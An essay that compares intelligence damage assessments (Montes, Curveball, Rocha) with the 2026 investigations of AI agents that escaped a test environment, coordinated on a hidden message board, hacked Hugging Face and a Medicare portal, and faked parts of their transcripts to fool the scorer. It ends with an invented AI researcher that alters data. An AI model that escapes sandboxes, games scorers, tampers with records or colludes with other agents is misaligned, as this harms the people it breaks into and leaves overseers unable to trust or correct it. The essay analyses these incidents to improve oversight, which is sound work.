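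A stronger criticism of her work is that the intelligence she used may have been unreliable. Michelle Van Cleave, who was National Counterintelligence Executive when the office issued its damage assessment, told Congress in 2012 that Montes had "compromised all Cuban-focused collection programs" (quoted by the Center for a Free Cuba). The Cubans could then have hidden or falsified what the Americans overheard. Havana also controlled the CIA's agents in Cuba until 1987, during Montes's first years at the DIA. Even a scrupulous analyst could therefore have written a misleading paper from these reports.

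Those who consider her analysis mainstream can point to the other agencies that worked on the 1998 assessment and to the later review of the biological weapons question. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General also found that Montes's reputation was much higher inside the Pentagon than outside it. Many defence officials called her "Ms. Cuba", some grudgingly, while some analysts and managers elsewhere found her emotional and unyielding about Latin America. People outside the Pentagon would have had little reason to defer to her, so agreement from the CIA or the State Department is better evidence that her analysis was mainstream than agreement from her own office.

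Politicians continued to cite the assessment after Montes's conviction. Kathy Castor, a Democratic congresswoman from Florida, quoted it in a letter asking President Obama to remove Cuba from the list of state sponsors of terrorism. Americas Quarterly objected that its author was a confessed spy. Her authorship is a good reason to recheck the evidence, but the conclusion could still be correct.

### A correct conclusion from a disloyal author

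Haver's team could treat a report from a controlled source as suspect because the report's value depended on whether the source was telling the truth. An analyst's paper depends more on its evidence and reasoning, which another analyst can check. If the evidence still supports the conclusion, withdrawing the paper as disinformation could mislead customers into believing the opposite.

Montes's paper could be true and still mislead by what it left out, as feed material can. Havana had good reason to want Washington to think Cuba was weak, because Montes and others feared an American invasion, and a weak country gives less excuse for one. The obvious place to look for omissions in the 1998 assessment is Cuban espionage, which Montes knew far more about than her colleagues and had strong reason to keep quiet about.

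Her arrest should also have reduced confidence in the conclusion, even if the conclusion was right. Suppose a reader in 1998 at first gives even odds that Cuba's army is too weak to threaten its neighbours. The end of the subsidies and photographs of idle equipment raise the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. The reader trusts Montes enough that her agreement triples the odds, and two other analysts each double them. The odds are now 48 to 1, or about 98%.

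After the arrest, the reader decides that Montes would have called Cuba weak whatever the evidence showed, so her opinion no longer counts and the odds fall to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the other two analysts were only repeating what she had taught them, their opinions don't count either, and the odds return to 4 to 1. The conclusion is still probably true, but the chance that it is wrong has risen from about 2% to 20%. It could be higher if Montes also kept contrary reports from the reader.

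### Joint drafting and the colleagues she taught

Other agencies' reviewers made it hard for Montes to insert a false statement. The CIA and the National Security Agency had their own reporting on Cuba, so someone would probably have challenged a claim that contradicted it. But reviewers mostly respond to the text in front of them, so they are less likely to notice a missing topic or a report the drafter chose not to mention, especially if she knows the subject better than they do.

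Joint drafting also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible afterwards. After six organisations have negotiated a paragraph, a reassuring phrase in it may have come from Montes, from a cautious CIA analyst or from a compromise between two stronger versions. A reviewer could trace the changes with every draft and set of comments, but with only the published text has to treat the whole document as partly hers. Much of what the American government wrote about Cuba in the 1990s was partly hers in this sense.

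Her colleagues were also poorly placed to check her work. The citation for the award Tenet presented praised her for encouraging a "collegial strategy among analysts working (Cuba)". People who had learned the subject from her, or discussed it with her for years, might honestly find her papers reasonable because they shared her assumptions. Their agreement was therefore weak evidence that the papers were sound, as Golitsyn's agreement with Bagley had been weak evidence about Nosenko.

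A reviewer who had never worked with Montes would be more independent, but would probably know less about Cuba. A practical solution would be to pair an outsider with a Cuba specialist from another agency and have them write a new assessment from the raw reports before reading hers. The new study of biological weapons came fairly close to this, though its authors almost certainly knew about the 1998 findings.

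### What is still classified

The damage assessment of January 2005 remains classified. Kilroy, a political scientist and former Army intelligence officer, writes in a 2023 article that he searched the CIA's archives and the National Security Archive, a private collection of declassified documents, for a redacted copy of what appears to be this report and found none. Some writers, including the Center for a Free Cuba, have mistaken the inspector general's report of 16 June 2005 for the damage assessment.

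Few officials may have read the damage assessment on Montes. The inspectors complained that agencies share such assessments so narrowly that others cannot learn from them. They cited a 1997 review which found that reports on the Ames case had gone to only a handful of government offices. The Justice Department also refused to let the inspectors read its classified report on Hanssen, although Congress had told them to use it as a model. An analyst who had relied on Montes's papers in the 1990s may therefore never have learned the reviewers' opinion of them.

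Some questions about her spying also remain open. In early 1987 she spent five weeks in El Salvador on her first official trip abroad. Weeks after she visited one army base there, guerrillas attacked it. Kilroy writes that she is thought to have given the Cubans details of the base's troops and security, though she has never admitted doing so.

The Bureau of Prisons released Montes in January 2023. Her plea agreement requires her to answer officials' questions for the rest of her life, so they may still be able to ask her about particular papers, which they can no longer do with Ames or Hanssen. The government has not announced whether it withdrew or corrected any of her papers.

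## Recalled reports and standing rules, since 2002

When a service withdraws a report, it sends a recall notice to the people who received the report. By then, analysts may have used the report in an estimate, and a minister may have repeated its claim in a speech without knowing where it came from. In the Marsh example, a notice withdrawing the colonel's report would mean nothing to the defence minister, who had read only the estimate.

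The best-documented American failures of this kind concern two Iraqis who told Western intelligence services before the 2003 invasion that Saddam Hussein's government was making biological weapons in mobile plants. Both were fabricators, and nobody has shown that a hostile service directed either of them. Whether a source was controlled matters when a service tries to work out the purpose of the lies, because a controlled source's lies serve someone's plan and may match those of other sources. To recall the reports, though, the service has to find the same papers and warn the same readers whether the source was a trained agent or a man who wanted asylum.

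In 2004 President George W. Bush appointed a commission to examine American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. Most of the public detail about how the agencies handled the two men comes from its March 2005 report.

### The warning about Mohammad Harith

The Iraqi National Congress (INC), led by Ahmad Chalabi, was an alliance of exile groups that wanted to overthrow Saddam. It received American money and introduced Iraqi defectors to American intelligence officers. According to a speech in the Congressional Record (2006), the intelligence agencies had repeatedly warned that hostile services had penetrated the INC, so its defectors might also have been controlled sources.

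The Lawrence Journal-World's *Outsiders, defector helped make case for war* identified one of these defectors in 2004 as Mohammad Harith, an Iraqi major. He told the DIA in February 2002 that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile biological laboratories to evade inspectors. He passed a polygraph, according to The Vindicator's *Source wasn't trusted*, but DIA officers then found inconsistencies in his account and concluded that the INC had coached him. A foreign intelligence service and the CIA's operations directorate also thought he was a fabricator. In May 2002 the DIA issued a fabrication notice, a message warning other agencies that a source invents information.

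By July analysts were using Harith's report again. *America's Chalabi Legacy* (Parry, 2015) quotes a Senate committee's finding that five CIA assessments cited him. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint judgement by the American intelligence agencies, also cited him to support the other fabricator's story. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, relied on both men when he presented the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council.

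The DIA had warned its readers about Harith but had neither recalled his report nor attached the notice to it electronically. An analyst who searched the files for mobile laboratories that summer would have found the report without the warning. To connect the two, the analyst would have had to remember the notice and recognise the report as Harith's, although raw reports conceal their sources' names. The DIA had no procedure for reissuing a fabricator's earlier reports with a warning or a recall.

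Accounts of the notice's purpose also differ. The New York Times reported that it was an instruction to agencies to disregard Harith's information. But *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress* (Orton, 2019) summarises a 2006 Senate report in which the DIA said it had only meant to warn them.

The DIA had one more chance to stop the claim. A DIA division chief who knew about the notice attended both meetings at the CIA, on 2 and 3 February 2003, where officials checked Powell's draft. He said nothing because he did not realise that the passage about mobile laboratories drew on Harith. The DIA had not looked up which of its sources the draft used.

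The DIA sent a warning, unlike the CIA officers in the Ames case, but sent it separately from the report. A year after Powell's speech, George Tenet admitted that analysts had "missed a notice" about a source they had cited.

### Curveball

Curveball was the codename of Alwan, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. The German intelligence service questioned him and passed his answers to the DIA, which issued almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The DIA sent its questions for Curveball through the German service, which did not allow it direct contact with him, according to *CURVEBALL Background*, a memorandum by the DIA's director (Jacoby, 2005).

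The DIA's human intelligence staff did not try to find out whether Curveball was reliable. They saw their job as passing on reports for analysts to judge. From the reports, analysts could tell whether his story was consistent and technically possible, but not whether he had been where he said he was.

The first doubts about Curveball arose in May 2000, when a Defense Department official on loan to the CIA met him to find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent, since he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident. Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had told the Americans they could not meet him partly because he spoke none. By early 2001 the Germans were reporting that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him.

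That year two foreign services pointed out that satellite photographs contradicted him by showing a wall across the route he said the mobile plants took in and out of one site. American analysts set this aside, suggesting that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of Curveball's reporting but that some of his behaviour was typical of a fabricator.

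Around the time the October 2002 estimate went to press, a German official told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be inventing his story. He added that his service would deny this if anyone asked. The division chief passed the warning on but did not think it very important because he assumed the agencies had other sources. On 19 December one of his managers argued at a CIA meeting against relying on Curveball. A biological weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed and technically accurate, and that another source confirmed them. The manager answered that this showed only that Curveball had visited the places he described. The official who summarised the meeting played down her doubts.

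According to the National Security Archive, the German service refused to vouch for the reports or hand over the original transcripts. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify the reports. Powell gave his speech nine days later without hearing about these doubts.

The division chief later said that he had warned John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, in person and had mentioned the problem to Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. Both denied it. McLaughlin wrote in reply to the commission that he did not remember such a meeting and would have kept the claim out of the speech if anyone had made the doubts clear to him. The commission did not settle who was right, but it found that criticism of Curveball became milder as it moved up the CIA and when officers put it in writing.

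The CIA and the DIA recalled all of Curveball's reports in May 2004, fifteen months after the speech and four years after the first doubts. Much of the evidence had been available for months. In September 2003 investigators in Iraq learned that Curveball's office had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said its secret programme began. He had also been abroad in 1998, the year he said he was present at an accident that killed twelve workers. By the end of October, analysts on the investigation in Iraq were calling his reporting "all false". The CIA obtained his travel records by January 2004 and questioned him in March, when he could not explain the wall.

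The CIA's inspector general found that managers delayed because they wanted the weapons search in Iraq to finish, they hoped to question Curveball first, and their analysts still disagreed. Some analysts also said that managers worried about how withdrawing the reports would look to the agency's leaders and to policymakers. Waiting had some justification, since withdrawing true reports would also have done harm. But the agency could have told customers in October 2003 that it doubted Curveball, without first proving that he was lying.

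### Correcting the papers

The commission found that American agencies had no electronic record of which sources each finished paper or briefing relied on. A service could therefore recall a report without being able to find everything its analysts had based on it.

The October 2002 estimate attributed its judgement on mobile plants to several sources, but Curveball had supplied about 100 of the reports and three other Iraqis, including Harith, had supplied one each. Another of the three, an asylum seeker, took back his story in October 2003, but by March 2005 the DIA had neither recalled nor corrected his report. Without Curveball and Harith, only two reports remained, and the source of one of them had contradicted himself.

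The CIA corrected itself more thoroughly in the case of the Niger documents, which supposedly recorded a sale of uranium to Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency quickly identified them as forgeries. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. In early April 2003 the CIA recalled the three reports based on the documents. On 17 June it informed Tenet that the remaining evidence was too weak to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad, and an intelligence official briefed the Senate and House committees over the next two days. The CIA had therefore revised its conclusion and informed its customers, as well as recalling the reports. But American officials had received copies of the documents in October 2002, and the invasion had begun by the time of the recall.

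An intelligence paper may also need correcting when no source has lied. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate treated aluminium tubes bought by Iraq as evidence of a nuclear programme. CIA analysts later accepted that the tubes were most likely for rockets, but by March 2005 the agency had not published a new assessment.

The commission recommended that analysts keep a copy of every paper with its sources marked, so that agencies could identify papers that relied on reports they later changed. By then the DIA had begun to reissue fabricators' reports with the notice attached, and the CIA's director was working on a system to link reports, notices and corrections across all the agencies. Since 2007 a separate directive has required analysts to cite sources in the papers they distribute. A service can use these citations to find every paper that cites a recalled report, but it still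 cannot search for conversations about the report or for an analyst's general impression of Iraq that came partly from Curveball.

Congress also ordered a damage assessment of the government's dealings with the INC. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the United States Government's Relationship with the Iraqi National Congress* (2008) lists the questions, including who had received the INC's information and what decisions they had made because of it. Haver's team had asked the Pentagon a similar question about Ames. The National Counterintelligence Executive requested the inspectors' help in January 2005. They reported on compromised secrets in June 2006 and on the remaining questions in June 2008. The government removed the answer about decisions from the version it released.

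### Directive 732

The main American rules on damage assessments are in Intelligence Community Directive 732, dated 27 June 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments*. The directive requires agencies to conduct an assessment when a known or suspected disclosure or compromise of classified national intelligence may harm national security. Before the directive, Woolsey and Tenet had each decided when to order one.

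If the secrets came from and affect only one agency, the head of that agency conducts the assessment, after checking this with the National Counterintelligence Executive. If several agencies or departments are affected, they conduct a joint assessment, and the Director of National Intelligence may appoint the executive to lead it. The executive's office has since become part of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center.

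These rules mainly cover the disclosure of secrets. Neither Harith nor Curveball is known to have revealed an American secret, so ODNI would not clearly have required an assessment of either case. Agencies may, but need not, also assess the loss, misuse or unauthorised modification of intelligence. That provision comes closest to covering false information, but "modification" more naturally describes tampering with an existing file.

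Assessors must identify the compromised sources, methods, technologies, plans and partnerships, and describe how the compromise happened. They must consider how much information was involved, how highly classified it was, how long the leak lasted and how long the affected systems will remain in use. They must also look for foreign involvement, assess whether the secrets are likely to spread further, and identify where more damage could occur if nobody acts. Where appropriate, they must recommend how to prevent another case. These requirements do not include tracing tainted reports into finished papers.

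The directive requires agency heads to notify the Director of National Intelligence promptly of a compromise, and one of its stated aims is to produce "timely" assessments, but it sets no deadline for starting or finishing them. A team could still take as long as the Montes assessors did. The directive also does not require anyone to send customers an interim warning.

The sharing rules partly address the Pentagon inspectors' complaint that too few officials saw the assessments of earlier cases. The executive must give copies to the affected agencies, let them check drafts for factual errors and share the lessons with other agencies. Agency heads must carry out the recommended measures and report that they have done so. An agency must consult the Director of National Intelligence's office before warning an allied government, and it will not normally tell that government which security weakness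 allowed the loss.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed Directive 732 in April 2026. There is no public sign of an amendment, and no public evaluation has appeared. Damage assessments are usually classified, so outsiders cannot check whether agencies follow the rules.

### Manuel Rocha

In December 2023 federal prosecutors charged Manuel Rocha, a former American ambassador to Bolivia, with secretly working for Cuba. He had boasted to an undercover FBI agent that he had served Cuba for forty years. Thrush, Londoño and colleagues reported that the case had already prompted an internal damage assessment. Rocha pleaded guilty, and in April 2024 a judge sentenced him to fifteen years in prison.

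*Prosecutors aim to strip U.S. citizenship from diplomat-turned-spy* (Goodman and Mustian, 2026) reports that Rocha admitted first making contact with Cuban intelligence in Chile in 1973. He told the undercover agent that his last contact was in 2016 or 2017. Assessors therefore have to cover more than forty years, far longer than in the Ames or Montes cases. During those years he served in several Latin American embassies and at the White House, and from 2006 to 2012 he advised the military command for the region. Each employer has its own records, and some of his early work predates electronic files. Directive 732 covers the classified national intelligence he saw, but departments follow their own policies for other information, which probably includes much of a diplomat's daily work.

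The American Foreign Service Association's *The Puzzling Story of Manuel Rocha* identifies Rocha's time in Honduras, from 1987 to 1989, as potentially among his most useful to Havana. He had given up a post in Italy to work in Central America, and Honduras was then a base for the Contras, whom Cuba opposed. A list of the files he read there could help assessors estimate what he gave away.

They would learn much less from it about how he used his influence. In 2002, as ambassador, Rocha publicly warned Bolivians that electing Evo Morales, a left-wing leader of coca growers, could cost them American aid. Morales's support rose, and he came a close second. The election result cannot show whether Rocha meant to help him or misjudged the voters, as a loyal ambassador could have done.

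The prosecution gave assessors little help with these questions. Prosecutors had to prove that Rocha worked for Cuba, not which secrets he passed on, and his plea avoided a trial that might have revealed more. The Miami Herald noted that the court papers did not describe the sensitive information he could have seen. Rocha called his work "more than a grand slam", but he was trying to impress a man he took for a Cuban officer. The Justice Department announced that his plea agreement requires him to assist with any damage assessment. Unlike Hanssen's questioners, the officials who interviewed him are not known to have a file from the other side to check his answers against.

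On 15 April 2024 Rubio (2024), then a senator from Florida, wrote to the secretary of state asking how the department's assessment was progressing. He became secretary of state the following January, and the department has not published a result. Federal officials questioned Rocha during his first months in prison, but it is unclear what they learned. In May 2026, when prosecutors sued to take away his citizenship, Goodman and Mustian reported that the FBI, the CIA and the State Department had spent two years trying to find out what he had given Cuba.

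## Investigating what AI agents had done, 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies had to find out what their own software had done without permission, and they had much better records than the officials who questioned Manuel Rocha. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The company running it usually keeps a transcript of its actions and their results. The transcript often includes the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

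The companies faced the first question of any damage assessment, how much the other party obtained or reached, even though no foreign service had recruited these agents. They had to decide whom to warn before they had a full answer.

### The warnings before 20 July

On 8 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability began reaching the internet from a test environment meant to be isolated. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

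OpenAI's technical report of 26 August listed the signs the company had missed. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board on an internal server, where agents left notes for one another. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test and the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. They took it offline, and the tests resumed two days later on a rebuilt server. The managers handling incidents did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, although responders had known about the message board since June. Doubts about Curveball had similarly weakened as they were passed up through the CIA.

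Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI's staff to files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and the next day they found Hugging Face login credentials among them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. The match was strong because the two companies had collected this evidence separately.

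State attorneys general (2026) complained in a letter of 4 August that OpenAI had discovered its role only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI's own chronology supports them. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected that OpenAI had let its tests continue after both earlier alerts. This is correct except for the two-day interruption in July. OpenAI conceded that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It also claimed that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate probably overstates the new system's ability, because OpenAI expanded the system after learning what the agents had done.

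By 23 July OpenAI had shut down every job using the family of research models mainly responsible and locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It found one more version on 29 July. According to a notice updated that day (OpenAI, 2026), CrowdStrike, a security company, was checking OpenAI's account of what the models had done on both companies' networks. METR, a nonprofit group that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, were to examine the agents' behaviour.

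### What the outside reviewers could inspect

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in unusual detail. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they spoke at some length with nine of its researchers. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models.

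They worked mainly from a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and a collection of eventually about 1,300 transcripts that included the chains of thought. From these they established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

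The collection was far from complete at first. OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search can miss agents whose part in the attack nobody has noticed. On the second visit the reviewers therefore took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the reviewers found the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

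OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The reviewers traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more only to an agent in the collection. A report based only on the first two visits would have described the attack from less than a third of the evidence. Ames's reviewers could not have checked his conversations with the KGB in Rome this way, because there was no American record of them to sample.

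The reviewers could not question the research model mainly responsible for the attack because OpenAI had encrypted it and barred even its own researchers from using it. With access, they could have repeated the test on a new copy to see how often it behaved the same way, although the copy would have had no memory of the attack. Their remit also did not include assessing whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

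The investigators had agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they cooperated and whether the test had encouraged them. OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the alerts and the agents' behaviour in training were out of scope. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team, give only the shorter period starting on 7 July.

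OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the chains of thought, so METR paraphrased others. METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had cut nothing else important to the report's conclusions. It also admitted that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stood by its findings. One commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong, an internet forum, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

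Both reports appeared on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, whereas the Ames assessment took twenty months. METR had to cover only eighteen days, compared with nine years for Haver's team, and had no criminal trial to wait for.

### Why the agents did it

Assessors usually learn a spy's motives from what he says after his arrest, when he has reasons to lie. METR could read what the agents had written while they were deciding what to do. It had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label the reasons they gave, with more than one label allowed per agent. It labeled 97 as looking for information about the scorer, the program that marked the test, and 89 as looking for solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts. METR also had it label each agent's main reason, which was information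 about the scorer for about 60% and solutions or past attempts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

OpenAI gave a simpler explanation in its own report, that the agents were cheating by looking for the answers online. According to Hugging Face's account of the attack, as described by Fortune (2026) in July, they were also looking for answers. METR's version fits the other evidence better. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the code that each task required as proof of success, so they did not need to steal it. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the code, and they hoped that Hugging Face held information about how to deceive the scorer. OpenAI had not in fact switched on that check.

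OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents that looked for another way to pass were apparently the ones with impossible tasks. This evidence does not depend on reading the agents' reasoning.

METR checked a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were exceeding their instructions. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

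A model might leave its real reasons out of its chain of thought. METR searched for agents that planned to doctor their reasoning to fool the scorer and found no evidence of it. Agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, and some wrongly assumed that nobody would look at their reasoning. This makes the chains of thought better evidence than a prisoner's statement, though the absence of such plans doesn't prove that nothing else influenced the agents.

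### Altered transcripts and an unreliable reader

Some agents had tampered with the records that the reviewers relied on. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had faked part of what the transcript displayed. One showed a test word as the output of a command that could not have produced it. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments aimed at the automated scorer rather than at people. METR expected the true number to be somewhat higher because its search had missed at least one case it knew about. It also could not rule out subtler changes.

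OpenAI, however, reported that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, though OpenAI may have been referring to a different copy of the logs or counting different attempts. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. METR's finding is more specific, and it is safer to assume that agents of this ability can alter some records of their own work.

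The copy of the message board may also have been incomplete. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had deleted or changed anything important, because it had seen them try and fail. But it had no transcripts from the days after 13 July, when the agents gained more access. METR estimated that its transcripts held a little over 90% of the activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. Most of the rest was missing because the agents' working environments had reset or the transcripts had ended early.

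The investigation's greatest weakness was in how the transcripts were read. Many were millions of words or word fragments long, so the reviewers gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The copies made mistakes that the reviewers took some time to notice. One missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The copies also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-looking description, and the copy's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

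GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. Similarly, the CIA division that had issued the tainted Soviet reports had helped to review them. METR found no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but could not be sure it would have noticed. It also wrote that reading the transcripts might have made Sol more likely to side with other agents. METR accepted the risk because people could not have read the material in the time available.

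### What OpenAI's own search covered

OpenAI also used improved detection methods to review the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of training and test runs before July. It found that cheating and unauthorised probing of the systems around the agents had both increased during the training that led to the research model, before the July test began. OpenAI had sometimes rewarded this behaviour by accident.

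This was a search for misconduct, not a check of whether a model's work was correct. A few OpenAI employees had used the research model for internal research. Neither OpenAI's plan of action nor METR's seven questions included re-examining that research, and neither organisation reported that anyone had done so. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and using models derived from the research model. METR had no mandate to investigate whether the model had influenced OpenAI's public products less directly, for example by producing training data for them.

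On 4 September outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), they reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the episode public and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. According to the headline of Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026), the company had stayed silent for weeks, so the problem was disclosure as well as detection.

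Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September that its agents had made more extensive efforts to evade monitoring than the company had disclosed, and cited reports that it had restricted independent auditing. Casar was still asking how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission during training or testing. OpenAI had separately disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during security tests run by outside evaluators, including Britain's AI Security Institute. Those cases might not have appeared in a search of OpenAI's own runs.

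### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests. The Turkish news service Anadolu Agency reported that the cases dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest at least three months after it happened. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's first notice about Hugging Face, which suggests but does not prove that OpenAI's case prompted Anthropic to review its own tests.

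Two days earlier, METR had urged companies to keep systematic logs of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR ideally wanted independent researchers to do this work, or at least review it. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

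As a precaution while it dealt with the problem, Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August. Kahn (2026) also mentions the pause in training in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*.

The total of three is reliable only if the search was thorough. A company that looks only at security tests it knows were misconfigured will miss any breach that happened during other work, such as the one OpenAI discovered in August.

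### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal test gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read some non-public files. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the case on 11 August. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* attributes the discovery to OpenAI's wider review of its models' behaviour, which began after the Hugging Face incident. The Australian government's own systems had not detected the breach, so it might have remained unknown without the review.

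OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 30 days after finding it. It emailed a public mailbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, keeps for reports of security weaknesses. The agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and electronic intelligence service, on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public just over a week later.

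OpenAI attributed the 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. CIA managers had given a similar reason for waiting to withdraw Curveball's reports. A company does need to be reasonably sure before it tells a government that it has broken into the government's website, but OpenAI could have sent Australia an early warning, marked as unconfirmed, so that the agency could preserve its logs. In July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on the same day it found Hugging Face's credentials, when it only suspected a connection.

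OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. The company said the agent had seen combined health statistics and internal file names. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese likewise reports no sign of a wider compromise. The portal did not hold individual medical records, which makes both statements easier to believe. TechRadar reported that the agent had also written files to an internal server, and that their contents were not public.

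Australia began a forensic investigation with help from its Signals Directorate, so for this breach the victim could check OpenAI's account against its own records. Officials also looked at three other websites that the agents might have entered, run by a national health statistics body and two state agencies. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the activity there appeared to be normal use of public information. A separate taskforce is considering whether anyone broke the law and whether the government's procedures suit incidents caused by AI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages show the government was also slow to respond.

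## Applying the procedure to a distrusted AI researcher

After the break-ins of 2026, AI companies looked for things their agents had done without permission. No company has announced a review of the research that a distrusted model had done with permission. Such a review would be closer to the Ames and Montes reviews, and probably much larger, because AI now does much of the research at some laboratories.

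Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic thinks this overstates the gain in productivity. In September the company announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of the work Anthropic measured.

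The 26% is partly Claude's own estimate. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records, Claude studied how staff had done them, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated each one was. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, cautions that nearly all the public evidence comes from patchy, voluntary company releases. Even if the true share were half as large, a laboratory that stopped trusting such a system would have a great deal of work to reconsider.

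In an invented example, a laboratory has used an AI model called Tern since January 2026 to write code, run experiments, summarise other people's papers and recommend what to try next. By October Tern has produced 10,000 results, counting every program, experiment, proof or report that someone else could use. That month a researcher finds that Tern altered the data behind a September report, which made a training method look better than it was. Nobody knows whether Tern did this once or hundreds of times.

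### Access and dates

Woolsey told Haver to begin with the information to which Ames "may have had access", and the laboratory can begin the same way. Its access settings show which files, datasets and computers Tern could use, and its version control system records who made each change to its programs. These records will miss some of Tern's work. A researcher may have pasted a paragraph from Tern into a memo under his own name, and a program that Tern wrote may have produced the data for a colleague's experiment.

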